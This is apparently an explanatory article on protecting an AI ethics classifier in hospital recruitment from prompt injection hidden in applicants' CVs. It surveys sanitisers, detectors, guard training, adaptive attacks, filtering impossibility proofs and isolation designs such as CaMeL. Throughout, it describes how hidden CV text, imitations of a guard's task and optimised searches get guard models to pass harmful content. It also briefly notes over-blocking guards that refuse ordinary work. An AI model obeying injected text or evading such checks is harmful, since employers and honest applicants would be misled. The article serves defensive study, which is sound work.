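*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses natural language inference, a technique for deciding whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, instead of a chatbot-style model. The method compares each part of the document with the operator's instructions and removes sentences that appear to be malicious orders. The paper reports attack success close to zero.

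These figures depend heavily on the test. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tried *PromptArmor* on six models that write and answer questions about a passage, using 17 types of injection. After cleaning, the models still followed the embedded instructions 66.3% of the time on average. *PromptArmor* came last, behind two simpler methods, a keyword list and a small text classifier, although it had looked strong in Wang and colleagues' comparison. An operator therefore has to test it on the documents that the classifier will receive.

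All of these methods also look for instructions, so even a perfect one would leave unchanged more than 90% of the hireEZ CVs that contain hidden text. Comparing sentences with the operator's task may even favour the applicant, because a false qualification closely matches a screening task.

### Extraction into fixed fields

An operator can also replace the CV with a form. A model reads the CV and fills in fields such as registration number, date of qualification and years of experience, and the classifier receives only the form. If software restricts each field to a number, a date or one item from a short list, the form cannot contain an instruction. A free-text field, such as "other relevant information", lets the applicant's wording back in.

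A model can still put wrong values in a fixed form. The software in Akdemir and Levy's system forced the model to return only a score for each criterion, but with no other defence, inserted text still changed the scores in about half of the experiments. The software fixed the format, but the model chose the scores after reading the CV.

Extraction can also fail without an attack. Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from CVs and asked each model to mark every qualification as present, absent or unclear. MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the removals, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%. If an ethics classifier received MiniMax-M3's form, the form would often list a nurse as holding a qualification that the CV never mentioned.

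Fixed fields are most useful when the hospital can check the value elsewhere. Software can check a claimed registration number against the regulator's records, but no database can confirm a claim like "shows good judgement".

### How many honest applicants would a detector flag?

Even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest applicants than dishonest ones, because so few CVs contain hidden text. Suppose a hospital group receives 10,000 CVs, of which 100 (1%) contain injected text. Suppose also, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of the injected CVs and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It would catch 90 of the 100 injected CVs but also flag 198 of the 9,900 honest ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged CVs would contain injected text.

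In general, if a share *π* of CVs contain injected text,

precision = *π* × recall / (*π* × recall + (1 − *π*) × false positive rate).

With *π* at 1%, the false positive rate matters far more than recall. In the same example, cutting it from 2% to 0.2% reduces wrongly flagged applicants from 198 to 20 and raises precision from 31% to 82%.

Zhang and colleagues ran almost exactly this test on 10,000 real CVs, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. They gave the extracted text to three general-purpose detectors. The counts below are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

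| Detector | Injected CVs caught, of 100 | Honest CVs flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 90 | 198 |
| PromptArmor | 7 | about 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | about 6 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | more than 9,000 |

DataSentinel caught most of the injected CVs only because it flagged nearly every CV. The other two tools wrongly flagged very few, but each missed at least 93 of the 100 injected CVs. This is less of a failure than it seems, because the tools look for instructions, and only 9.5% of the flagged CVs in the source data set contained any. If the test set had a similar mix, the 7 CVs PromptArmor caught could include most of those it was designed to find.

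hireEZ's own detectors did much better on false accusations. At the rates from the manual check, the cascade detector would flag about 128 of 10,000 CVs, 18 of them wrongly, and the visual analyser would flag about 97, 7 of them wrongly. A hospital that accused people only when both detectors agreed would flag about 83, and the hand check found no errors in a sample of 100 such cases. It would also miss about 33 true cases that one of the two detectors had found.

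The harm from a false alarm depends on how the software responds. The applicant loses nothing if it deletes a few invisible words and continues processing the application, but if it rejects the application, an honest nurse may lose a job because of a badly made template. Akdemir and Levy say they would rather make an attack fail than punish the applicant, since some applicants are desperate and others may not know the text is there.

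### False facts and lost evidence

Zhang and colleagues argue that no method that reads only the text can detect data injection, because a hidden skill reads exactly like a visible one. Their detectors look at the page instead, so they can find hidden skills, but they miss a false skill written in normal black type. To catch that lie, somebody has to check the claim against a source the applicant does not control.

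Deletion has the opposite problem, because it can remove facts the classifier needs. Suppose a nurse's CV asks the hospital not to contact her current employer until she has accepted an offer. Because the sentence instructs the reader, a sanitiser may mistake it for an injection and delete it. If the agent then proposes to ring that employer, the classifier will judge the call without her objection in its input. People often refuse consent by giving an instruction, and a moral verdict can depend on that refusal.

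Wang and colleagues' filter should handle this better than a blunt rule, because it takes the task into account and can keep orders that are relevant to it. But an operator who asks for a judgement of permissibility cannot list in advance everything that might be relevant. *PARSE* (2026), a paper on sanitising professional documents, raises the related hypothesis that *CommandSans* may wrongly delete the language of authority in specialised fields, such as the "shall" of legal documents. It also notes that *CommandSans* found no significant loss of usefulness on its own benchmarks. Those benchmarks were not built from professional documents, and their usefulness scores measure whether a model still completes its task, not whether a moral verdict stays the same.

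Deleting text can also destroy evidence that somebody tried to influence the verdict. An attempt to deceive the hospital may be relevant to whether it should waive a check for that applicant. *SPILLWAY* leaves a marker or placeholder where it removes text, and a hospital could also keep the deleted passage for a recruiter to read.

### A filter that reads the text is exposed to it

An applicant's wording can't influence rules about font size or colour, because these rules don't depend on what the words mean. They are also the least reliable way to distinguish an attack from an accident. hireEZ therefore passes suspicious excerpts to GPT-5, and *PromptArmor* passes whole documents to a language model. Applicants can try to influence these models too, for instance by making hidden text look accidental.

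The possible damage depends on what the filter is allowed to do. *CommandSans* labels tokens for deletion, so a deceived classifier can leave an injection in place or remove something useful, but it cannot add a sentence. The filter in Wang and colleagues' system writes out the cleaned document itself, so a successful attack could in principle make it write something that was in neither the CV nor the operator's instructions. An operator could prevent this by having ordinary software check that the output contains only words from the CV, in their original order.

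Published defences also tend to do worse against attacks designed to beat them, and Wang and colleagues accept that the most advanced attackers can break all existing defences.

### A theoretical limit on filtering

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, a good enough filter cannot be guaranteed to exist.

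The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way to seal a message quickly so that opening it takes a certain amount of computation. It requires that there be no faster way to open the puzzle. A hostile user seals a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises it as an innocent prompt. The model runs for long enough to open the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot open it, so it cannot distinguish the hostile prompt from an innocent one.

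The main theorem rests on several assumptions:

- time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved;
- the filter runs significantly faster than the model;
- the filter's developers can query the model in training, but the filter has no full access to its internal workings when in use;
- innocent prompts vary enough to leave room for a disguised message;
- the filter must let innocent prompts through with high probability.

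Under these conditions, for any source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of hostile prompts that the filter cannot tell apart from the innocent ones. Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, but only for kinds of rewriting that a watermark (a hidden statistical signal in a text) would survive.

The theorem applies only loosely to a CV. Ball and colleagues prove that a model exists for which filtering fails, and they accept that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. A commercial model that judges hiring decisions is not built to solve cryptographic puzzles hidden in a work history. The assumption about speed may not hold either. Guardrail models are often small, so a hospital could clean its CVs with a larger model than the classifier. Ball and colleagues reply that if a filter is as powerful as the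 model it protects, somebody has to make sure that the filter behaves well too. With CVs, the practical problem is that the applicant's text can influence the filter.

The theorem also does not cover a form with a few fixed fields, because a handful of dates and yes-or-no answers does not vary enough to hide a message. Replacing a page of prose with those answers also changes the text far more than the rewriting in the extended result does. In theory, this favours fixed fields, but they do not prevent someone from entering a false date. The theorem does not cover lies, since a false statement about a registration does not have to be hidden.

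Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check a model's output, such as an ethics classifier that checks an agent's proposed actions. They show that there can be a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They note that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. It is easy to tell whether the hospital's agent has skipped a register check, but it may be harder to tell whether a complicated staffing plan disadvantages one group.

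Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make a model safe with external filters alone. This follows from their results if it is read as a claim about guarantees. They also warn against dismissing contrived examples, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, that exploited a flaw once thought purely theoretical. But the theorem gives no estimate of how often a filter would fail on ordinary documents, so it is not evidence that cleaning CVs is useless.

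### The British government's advice

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position. In a post for the centre, David C says developers may never eliminate prompt injection, so organisations should manage it as a lasting risk. He advises buyers to beware of any vendor that claims to stop it, and to prefer vendors that understand how they reduce it.

The post does support some cleaning. It cites Microsoft's finding that marking untrusted data makes injection harder, and suggests that even simple tags can help. Akdemir and Levy's results only partly support this, since tags alone had little effect there. David C also recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may show up in the logs. A job applicant who gets only one attempt would leave no such trail, unless the same text appeared in many applications.

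David C's main advice is to put more effort into safeguards that do not depend on a language model and that limit what the system can do even if an injection succeeds. A register check that ordinary software enforces is one such safeguard. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

### Why clean the input at all?

Most people who hide text in CVs are not skilled attackers. In the hireEZ data, roughly 28% of the CVs with hidden instructions simply asked for a good result, and most of the rest combined well-known tricks. A defence that fails against an expert can still stop nearly all of these attempts, and hireEZ's cheaper detector costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV.

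Cleaning that removes everything people cannot see also forces dishonest applicants to put any instruction or false claim where a recruiter may read it. A visible instruction to an AI system is embarrassing, and an employer can check a false qualification. Applicants can still lie, as they could before language models, but they can no longer show the software something that is hidden from the recruiter.

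hireEZ's detectors also report which passage they found suspicious, so a recruiter can read it and decide whether it is a trick, a template error or a harmless list of skills. For this purpose the detector doesn't need to be perfect. If it shows a recruiter 128 passages from 10,000 CVs and 18 of them turn out to be innocent, the recruiter has wasted a few minutes and nobody has lost a job.

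## Can the classifier itself be trained to resist?

Training can make a guardrail model much harder to influence. In the most relevant experiment, training cut the bypass rate from 75% to about 1% on kinds of added text absent from the training data, but an attack designed against the trained model still usually succeeded.

This kind of hardening leaves the document unchanged, which avoids the risk that a sanitiser deletes something the verdict depends on. A hardened ethics classifier would judge everything in the CV as something the applicant wrote, even an order or an imitation of the hospital's policy, and would never treat it as part of its own task. It would also have to judge ordinary cases as accurately as before, since a model can resist every injection by blocking every action.

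*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, reports that almost all of these methods can be applied only by whoever trains the model. A hospital that rents a commercial model therefore depends on the supplier to apply them, but it could retrain an open guardrail model itself. The survey's one exception is Jatmo, which trains a model for a single task and never teaches it to follow instructions in general. That might suit a classifier, although the guards in Kanwat's benchmark already resisted most orders but failed against imitations of their task.

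### Boundary tokens

Early telephone networks had a similar weakness. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, recall that the tone marking the end of a call travelled over the same line as the caller's voice. People could produce that tone with a toy whistle and make free calls. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

StruQ tries to give language models something similar. Before a model reads a text, software splits it into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. A developer can reserve some of those numbers for boundary tokens, which mark where the untrusted document starts and ends. An applicant can type the name of a boundary token, but the software never converts those letters into the token itself, a protection that fences made of ordinary characters lack.

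The developer has to check that ordinary text cannot produce the reserved tokens. Kanwat found that ordinary text could produce 242 of the 249 tokens added to ShieldGemma's vocabulary, but none of the 1,000 added to Shieldstral's.

Even an unforgeable boundary is only another token to the model. *LTBD* (2026), a paper on learned boundary tokens, points out that separating the text does not by itself make a model respect the separation, so StruQ also trains the model. At least half of its training examples are ordinary. In the rest, the document contains a second instruction, but the correct output still answers the operator's instruction. The model learns to follow instructions outside the boundary and ignore those inside it.

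On two small, long-outdated models, this reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack to 2% or less. Attacks that a computer had optimised against the model succeeded more often, and the strongest still worked 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other. The models' ordinary answers were about as good as before.

### Training against the wrong answer

StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely, but it does little to make the attacker's preferred answer less likely, because a chatbot can write an enormous number of different answers. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore showed the model both answers and trained it to prefer the right one. Optimised attacks then succeeded at most 1% of the time on one model and 8% on another, compared with 27% and 45% under StruQ.

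A classifier that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" should gain less from this, because making one answer more likely automatically makes the other less likely. Chen and colleagues make the same point about classifiers in general. A guard that writes out its reasons before the verdict is more like a chatbot, so it could benefit more.

SecAlign also had a serious side effect. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested the result on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools. The trained model completed only 6.2% of the tasks, compared with 59.8% for the original. The injected instruction had always been in the same position during training, so the model had learned to ignore any instruction there. Sometimes that was the user's real request, and the model returned an empty reply. Varying the position and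 using the model's own answers as training examples raised the completion rate to 84.5%.

The improved model could still read instructions as content. When asked to rewrite commands without obeying them, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. This is encouraging because it suggests that when the nurse asks the hospital not to contact her current employer, a well-trained classifier could recognise her request as a refusal of consent. However, rewriting a sentence is much easier than weighing it correctly in a moral judgement.

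### A training target for guards

Two newer methods start from a simple idea: the trained model should respond to an injected document as the original model would respond to a clean copy. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, use the original model's reaction to the clean copy to score every token that the trained model writes. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, express the goal as

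P_ideal(answer | injected document) = P_original(answer | clean document).

The clean copy is available because the researchers add the injections themselves. The model learns to reason as though the injection were absent, which Peng and colleagues warn may hinder detectors that look for signs of an attack in the model's reasoning. A hospital might also want to know that an applicant had tried to influence the verdict, even if the attempt failed.

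For a guardrail model, this goal has another problem. The added text may itself be harmful, and a guard that has learned to ignore it will let it through. Kanwat therefore trained Shieldstral towards a different target:

target(*c*) = max( *f*₀(*c*), max over *s* in *S*(*c*) of *f*₀(*s*) ).

Here *c* is the whole content that the guard receives, and *S*(*c*) is the set of segments *s* it was built from, such as the original request and an added passage. The function *f*₀ gives the original guard's score for a text, from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and stays fixed during training. The formula takes the highest score that the original guard gives to the whole content or to any segment alone. The trained guard learns to give that score to the whole content.

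In one published example, the original guard scored a harmful request at 0.999. With harmless-looking text added, the score fell to 0.023, well below the blocking threshold of 0.5. If the added passage scores close to 0 on its own, the target is

max(0.023, 0.999, 0) = 0.999.

Training adjusts the guard by means of a loss, a number that grows as its score *q* moves away from the target *t*:

loss = −*t* log *q* − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *q*).

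With *t* = 0.999, a score of 0.023 gives a loss of about 3.77, while a score of 0.999 gives about 0.008. Training therefore pushes the guard strongly back toward its original verdict.

Using the maximum as the target also trains the guard to catch harmful text that follows harmless text. Suppose a harmless question scores 0.01 and a harmful passage after it scores 0.98. The target is at least 0.98, so the guard can't match it by scoring only the question. If the target came from a clean copy that contained only the question, it would be 0.01, and the guard would learn to approve the harmful passage. The score for the whole content, *f*₀(*c*), covers passages that are harmless separately but harmful together, but only if the original guard could already detect that harm.

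Kanwat's 16,250 training examples consisted of 5,000 items, each used once unaltered and twice with added text, and 1,250 harmless texts with a form-like structure. The structured texts were meant to teach the guard not to block content just because it has headings and labels. Training requires knowing where the segments begin and end, but the finished guard reads the content as a whole. A training run took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so cost need not stop a hospital from trying this.

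### Results on Shieldstral and other guards

The table shows Shieldstral's results at a threshold of 0.5. Kanwat measured the bypass rate with forms of imitation, harmless passages and wording that did not appear in training. Kanwat ran the training without boundary tokens twice, so the table gives a range where the two results differed. The last column gives the share of harmless items followed by harmful text that the guard correctly flagged.

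| Version of the guard | Bypass rate | Unaltered harmful items caught | Harmless items blocked | Harmful text after harmless text caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 100% |
| Boundary tokens only | 76.8% | 47.8% | 5.4% | 100% |
| Training only | 0.8–1.6% | 46.4–46.7% | 5.2–5.3% | 100% |
| Training and boundary tokens | 0.9% | 46.9% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Training towards a clean copy | 2.1% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 0.8% |

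Boundary tokens had no effect without training, as StruQ's design would suggest, and added less than one percentage point of protection with it. Most of the benefit came from training the guard in how to treat the content.

A low bypass rate can be misleading, as the clean-copy result shows. The guard trained on clean copies resisted imitations almost as well as the others, but it missed nearly all harmful text that came after harmless text. The original guard had caught all of it, so the training created this weakness. When the harmful passages were new to it, the guard trained on the maximum caught between 95.5% and 98.7% of them.

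Detection of unaltered items changed little, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the version with boundary tokens, the 95% interval for the change in harmful items caught ran from a fall of 5.0 points to a rise of 4.8. The original guard supplied the training targets, so training could not have improved detection much, and a guard that misses half of all harmful items will still miss about half afterwards.

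Kanwat also trained Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, in an easier test that reused the same harmless passages. Llama Guard 3's bypass rate fell from 82.0% to 2.5%, but it also wrongly flagged more of the harmless texts that contained a harmless imitation of its task, 22.5% instead of 2.4%. These false alarms rose from 10.5% to 25.9% on Qwen3Guard, and only from 0.2% to 0.7% on Shieldstral. Kanwat does not know why the increase differs so much between models.

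The new false alarms may affect few honest applicants, because they were concentrated on text that copied the guard's own task, which few honest CVs would do. Llama Guard 3 flagged 23.4% of ordinary forms, FAQs and similar texts before training and 23.0% after, although many of those texts were also in the training data. Its false positive rate on all harmless items fell slightly.

*DARWIN* (2026) describes a training method that might limit such errors. It disguises both harmless and harmful prompts until the guard misjudges them, then trains the guard on the disguised versions along with the originals. Because some of the disguised prompts are harmless, the guard can't simply learn that an unusual format means harm.

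### Ordinary adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks labelled with the correct answers. Kanwat also tried a plain version of this, using the same kinds of examples but giving each a fixed label of harmful or harmless instead of a score from the original guard. In the easier test, this cut the bypass rate from 85.1% to about 1%, slightly better than the 1.2–2.0% from training on the maximum.

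The guard caught 83.3% to 84.6% of unaltered harmful items, compared with about 47% for the original guard. This is probably because it learned from correct labels instead of copying the original's mistakes. It also blocked 12.6% to 14.9% of harmless items, compared with about 6% for the original.

If somebody added an imitation to 1,000 harmful items, then at the measured rates the original guard would miss about 880 in total, the guard trained on the maximum about 540, and the one with ordinary adversarial training about 170. An operator who looked only at bypass rates would think the last two were equally good.

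However, ordinary adversarial training left the guard with the same weakness as training towards a clean copy. The guard caught only 8.0% to 8.6% of cases in which harmful text followed a harmless item and an imitation of the task. Because it had been trained to give the correct label for the original item, it had learned to ignore what came later.

The improvement in detection may also shrink on new material. The training and test items came from the same public collections, and Young found that guards can do much worse on prompts from outside such collections. The newly trained guard blocked less than 1% of a set of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, while the original blocked about half, so the new guard may have learned to recognise the style of that set. Kanwat prefers the maximum because it preserves the original guard's judgement, but that helps only if the judgement was good.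 A developer could perhaps combine correct labels with the maximum by labelling an item harmful whenever any part of it is harmful.

### What an adaptive test measures

The results above for Kanwat's guards do not come from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a test without adaptive attacks has very limited use. Their guide covers machine learning in general, with a focus on image recognition, but Kanwat followed it.

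Testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a randomly chosen key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by using the system. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately.

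Meta-SecAlign training gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model almost no protection against an adaptive attack. On AgentDojo tasks, the attack succeeded 78.8% of the time against the trained model and 81.3% of the time against the same model with no defence. A fixed attack succeeded against the trained model only 2.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks still work and that prompt injection remains unsolved.

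After Kanwat's guard was trained, an adaptive search with access to the guard's score got 47 of 50 harmful items past it. That number fell to 34 when the guard also had boundary tokens.

That is a bypass rate of 94% or 68%, in a small test with one training run for each version. The earlier results still matter, because most people who tamper with a document will copy a known trick and will not see the classifier's score. A job applicant, for example, usually learns only whether they got the job. But if the hospital uses a guard that anyone can download, it can't count on keeping the scores secret. The word "hardened" therefore means little unless the developer also states which attacks the model faced, what the attackers knew and how many attempts they had. Kanwat recommends training the guard but never acting on its verdict alone.

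Newer training methods do better in adaptive tests, at least for general-purpose models. An attacker model trained against each defence succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. Peng and colleagues say future attacks may break their model too.

Chen and colleagues got similar results with SecPO by training the model on stronger attacks, which software generated against it as it learned. The same adaptive attack that succeeded on 78.8% of AgentDojo tasks against Meta-SecAlign did so on 8.8% against SecPO, even with 800 attempts per task. Performance on harmless tasks stayed about the same. Training a small model this way took 18 hours on 16 data-centre chips, but the team has released the resulting examples so that others can skip the step that needs the most computing.

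One of SecPO's tests is especially relevant to classifiers because its injections are close to the user's task, such as one that asks for a false diagnosis during a medical assessment. An injection in a CV is similar, since it usually concerns the question the classifier is already answering, which makes it harder to separate from the task. In 481 such cases, SecPO's model complied 12.3% of the time, compared with 55.1% for Meta-SecAlign's model and 58.8% for the undefended model. These were fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

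Companies are applying the same idea to commercial models. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above text from tools. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, the trained model held out 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8% before training. The training included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. After training, its answers to ordinary questions were preferred to those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

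These newer methods all have a different target from Kanwat's, and their results come from models that carry out tasks, so they don't show how well a guard would do with similar training. But training on stronger attacks helped those models, which suggests that Kanwat's adaptive result is not a permanent limit.

### When context should change the verdict

Kanwat's maximum suits content moderation better than moral judgement. A harmless passage does not make a request for a weapon acceptable, so judging the whole by its worst part is reasonable. But context can make an action permissible, as in Delphi's verdicts on killing a bear. Suppose a classifier scores "killing a bear" at 0.9 and "killing a bear to save a child" at 0.1. If the training treated "to save a child" as a separate segment, the target for the full phrase would be 0.9, and the classifier would learn to ignore a good reason.

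Kanwat's training mostly avoids this problem, because it splits content only where the attack generator has joined two texts, and leaves ordinary items whole. An ethics classifier would also need training examples of documents with genuine consent or a valid exception, where the context should change the verdict, and of documents where the same words come from someone with no authority to grant an exception. The classifier can learn that distinction only if its input shows who made the statement.

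Hardening also does little against data injection, because StruQ and its successors train a model to ignore instructions in a document but still use its information. In Kanwat's method, the original guard supplies the training targets, so false claims that would change the original guard's output will probably change the trained guard's output too.

The training also depends on the software marking which text is untrusted. Peng and colleagues say their method cannot protect an agent that has to infer this from context. The agent's summary of a CV is a difficult case. If the software places the summary outside the boundary, the classifier may treat the applicant's claims in it as trusted. If the software places it inside, the classifier will be less likely to follow any instructions in the summary, but the classifier must still rely on it to learn what the agent proposes to do.

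## Why run the classifier as a separate model that does not read the document?

A classifier that never receives the CV cannot follow an instruction in it, even if the classifier is bad at resisting such instructions. This protection comes from the software that assembles the prompt and doesn't depend on the model's training. But the classifier knows less about the case, and the applicant's claims can still reach it through the agent.

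### The argument for separation

Hostile text may influence any model that reads it. *SPIDES* (2026), which describes a defence for agents that browse the web, makes the worst-case assumption that whenever a model's input contains untrusted content, the attacker can choose the model's response. Real attackers rarely have that much control, and one of the models in Akdemir and Levy's CV experiments resisted almost every insertion. But a design that is safe under the worst-case assumption stays safe when the hospital changes models or somebody invents a better attack.

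If an agent judges its own proposal in the same context, a document that influenced the proposal can also influence the verdict. A model's context is everything in its input when it produces an answer. If the agent reads the CV, proposes a job offer, and then has to say whether the offer is permissible, the CV is still in its context. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking agents' actions, extends this to the agent's own words by treating anything it writes after reading outside text, including its reasoning, as if it came from outside.

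It follows that the hospital should get its verdict from a model that never receives the CV. The two kinds of classifier compute different probabilities:

*p*(reads the CV) = P("impermissible" | policy, proposal, CV)

*p*(isolated) = P("impermissible" | policy, proposal).

The second formula does not include the CV, so the applicant cannot address the isolated classifier directly. But the agent read the CV before writing the proposal, so the applicant can still influence the classifier indirectly, to an extent that depends on how freely the agent can write. If the agent can only choose between "offer", "reject" and "ask for documents", the applicant can at most determine which of the three the classifier sees. But if the agent writes a paragraph of reasons, it can repeat the applicant's arguments almost unchanged.

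### Separate weights, separate context and hardening

Developers may call a classifier "independent" when it has separate weights, a separate context or special training, but these properties protect against different things.

A classifier that is a different model from the agent may make different mistakes, but it is still exposed to any injected text it reads. The five guards in Kanwat's benchmark were separate models, yet imitations of their task still got past them because the guards read the text containing them.

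A classifier with a separate context gets its own prompt, which leaves out the documents the agent has read. It can have the same weights as the agent. For example, the hospital could send the proposal, without the CV, to a fresh copy of the same model. If the hospital instead buys a second model from another company but pastes the CV into its prompt, the applicant can write instructions in the CV that reach both models.

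Hardening is most useful when some hostile text has to reach the classifier, and it still helps an isolated classifier if the agent copies part of the CV into its proposal.

### From the dual-LLM pattern to CaMeL

The idea of keeping untrusted text away from the model with power began with assistants rather than classifiers. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023), the software developer who named prompt injection, proposed dividing an assistant between two language models so that it could read e-mail without obeying the sender. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because the design assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment.

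Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between the privileged and quarantined models. If the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the controller fetches the e-mail and stores it under a label. The privileged model requests a summary of whatever has that label, and the quarantined model writes one. The controller stores the summary under a second label and shows it to the user. The privileged model receives only the labels. Willison allows one exception, where the quarantined model may pass on a category from a fixed list after software has checked that the category is on the list.

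Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that leaks text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a further weakness that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind later found. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's e-mail address in the notes of a meeting. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the model may return a different address, and the controller will follow the original plan but send the document there.

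The DeepMind team's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and also tracks where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. Special software runs the program and records that the address came from the notes and is therefore untrusted. A policy might let the assistant e-mail people the user already trusts, but require the user's approval for anyone else. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on the system, explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable. The policies then determine what the program may do with that value.

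Willison thinks CaMeL is the first credible defence because it doesn't use more AI to recognise attacks. He would consider a detector that catches 99% of attacks a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. The DeepMind team behind CaMeL says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything.

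CaMeL also doesn't stop untrusted data from determining which branch of a plan the program follows. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, calls this "branch steering". The hospital's plan might be to make an offer if the nurse's registration is confirmed and to ask for documents if it isn't. If the quarantined model takes a false confirmation from the CV, the program makes the offer while still following its plan.

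Fixed plans can also fail without an attack, for instance if an online service has moved to a new address. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require a change of plan or policy. A system can therefore score well on AgentDojo and still struggle in ordinary use. *Twin Agent* (2026) raises the same concern about long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to keep revising its approach.

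Xiang and colleagues also apply separation to a model that judges actions. They accept that some security decisions depend too much on context for ordinary rules, so a model has to make them. They argue that this model should receive a narrow, structured description rather than arbitrary outside text, and answer one limited question, such as whether a proposed change of plan is malicious. They concede that this gives no formal guarantee, but they aim to make crude attacks fail and successful ones require knowledge and effort.

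### Reducing a CV to fixed fields or a score

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. One of its ten case studies is a tool that ranks CVs.

In the simplest version, a single model reads all the CVs together, so one applicant can include text that promotes them or discredits the other candidates. In a safer version, a separate copy of the model reads each CV on its own, without tools. It fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience and highest degree, or gives the CV a score. A second step ranks the candidates using only the fields or scores.

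An applicant can no longer attack the other CVs but can still raise their own score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues remark that a particularly good-looking CV would have the same effect. That is true of the ranking, but a recruiter can check the claims in an impressive CV, and an inflated score contains none to check. Protecting other people's results also matters less for an ethics classifier, because the nurse who wants to skip the register check doesn't need to change anyone else's verdict.

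In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested fixed fields on three agents. The quarantined model could pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a preset list. They also capped list lengths so that nobody could encode a message as a long series of numbers. The table shows how often each agent completed its task without an attack, and how often an injection succeeded.

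| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, fixed fields | Injections succeeded, undefended | Injections succeeded, fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are expected given the design. However, Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that only supply false information, which they acknowledge could still mislead an agent.

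How much performance drops depends on the task. The scheduling agent performed just as well, because a meeting time fits easily into a field. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks without the written account of what went wrong that it normally relies on. Moral judgement is probably closer to fixing bugs, because the detail that decides a case is often one that nobody thought to create a field for.

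The shopping agent could also draw on reviews by many people. Its quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supported the product, and the agent used the median, which one dishonest review among many hardly moves. The hospital lacks this protection because a CV has only one author.

Fixed fields do make a classifier easier to test. If *M* is the set of all forms that the quarantined model could produce, the best an applicant can achieve is

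max over *m* in *M* of P("permissible" | policy, *m*).

With three yes-or-no fields, *M* has 2³ = 8 members. The hospital could run the classifier on all eight and have a person check the verdicts before the first nurse applies. It could never do this for every possible page of free text. The test would show how the classifier treats each form, but not whether a particular form is true.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

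Google's Chrome browser has an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, and a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks the agent's proposed actions (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The agent's planning model reads web pages, so anyone who can put text on a page can try to influence it. The critic, built with Gemini, receives only metadata about each proposed action and no unfiltered web content.

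The critic decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and either approves or rejects it. If it rejects the action, it gives the planning model feedback so the planner can try again. The planner can hand control back to the user if it keeps failing. Parker admits that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that it also has a simpler job.

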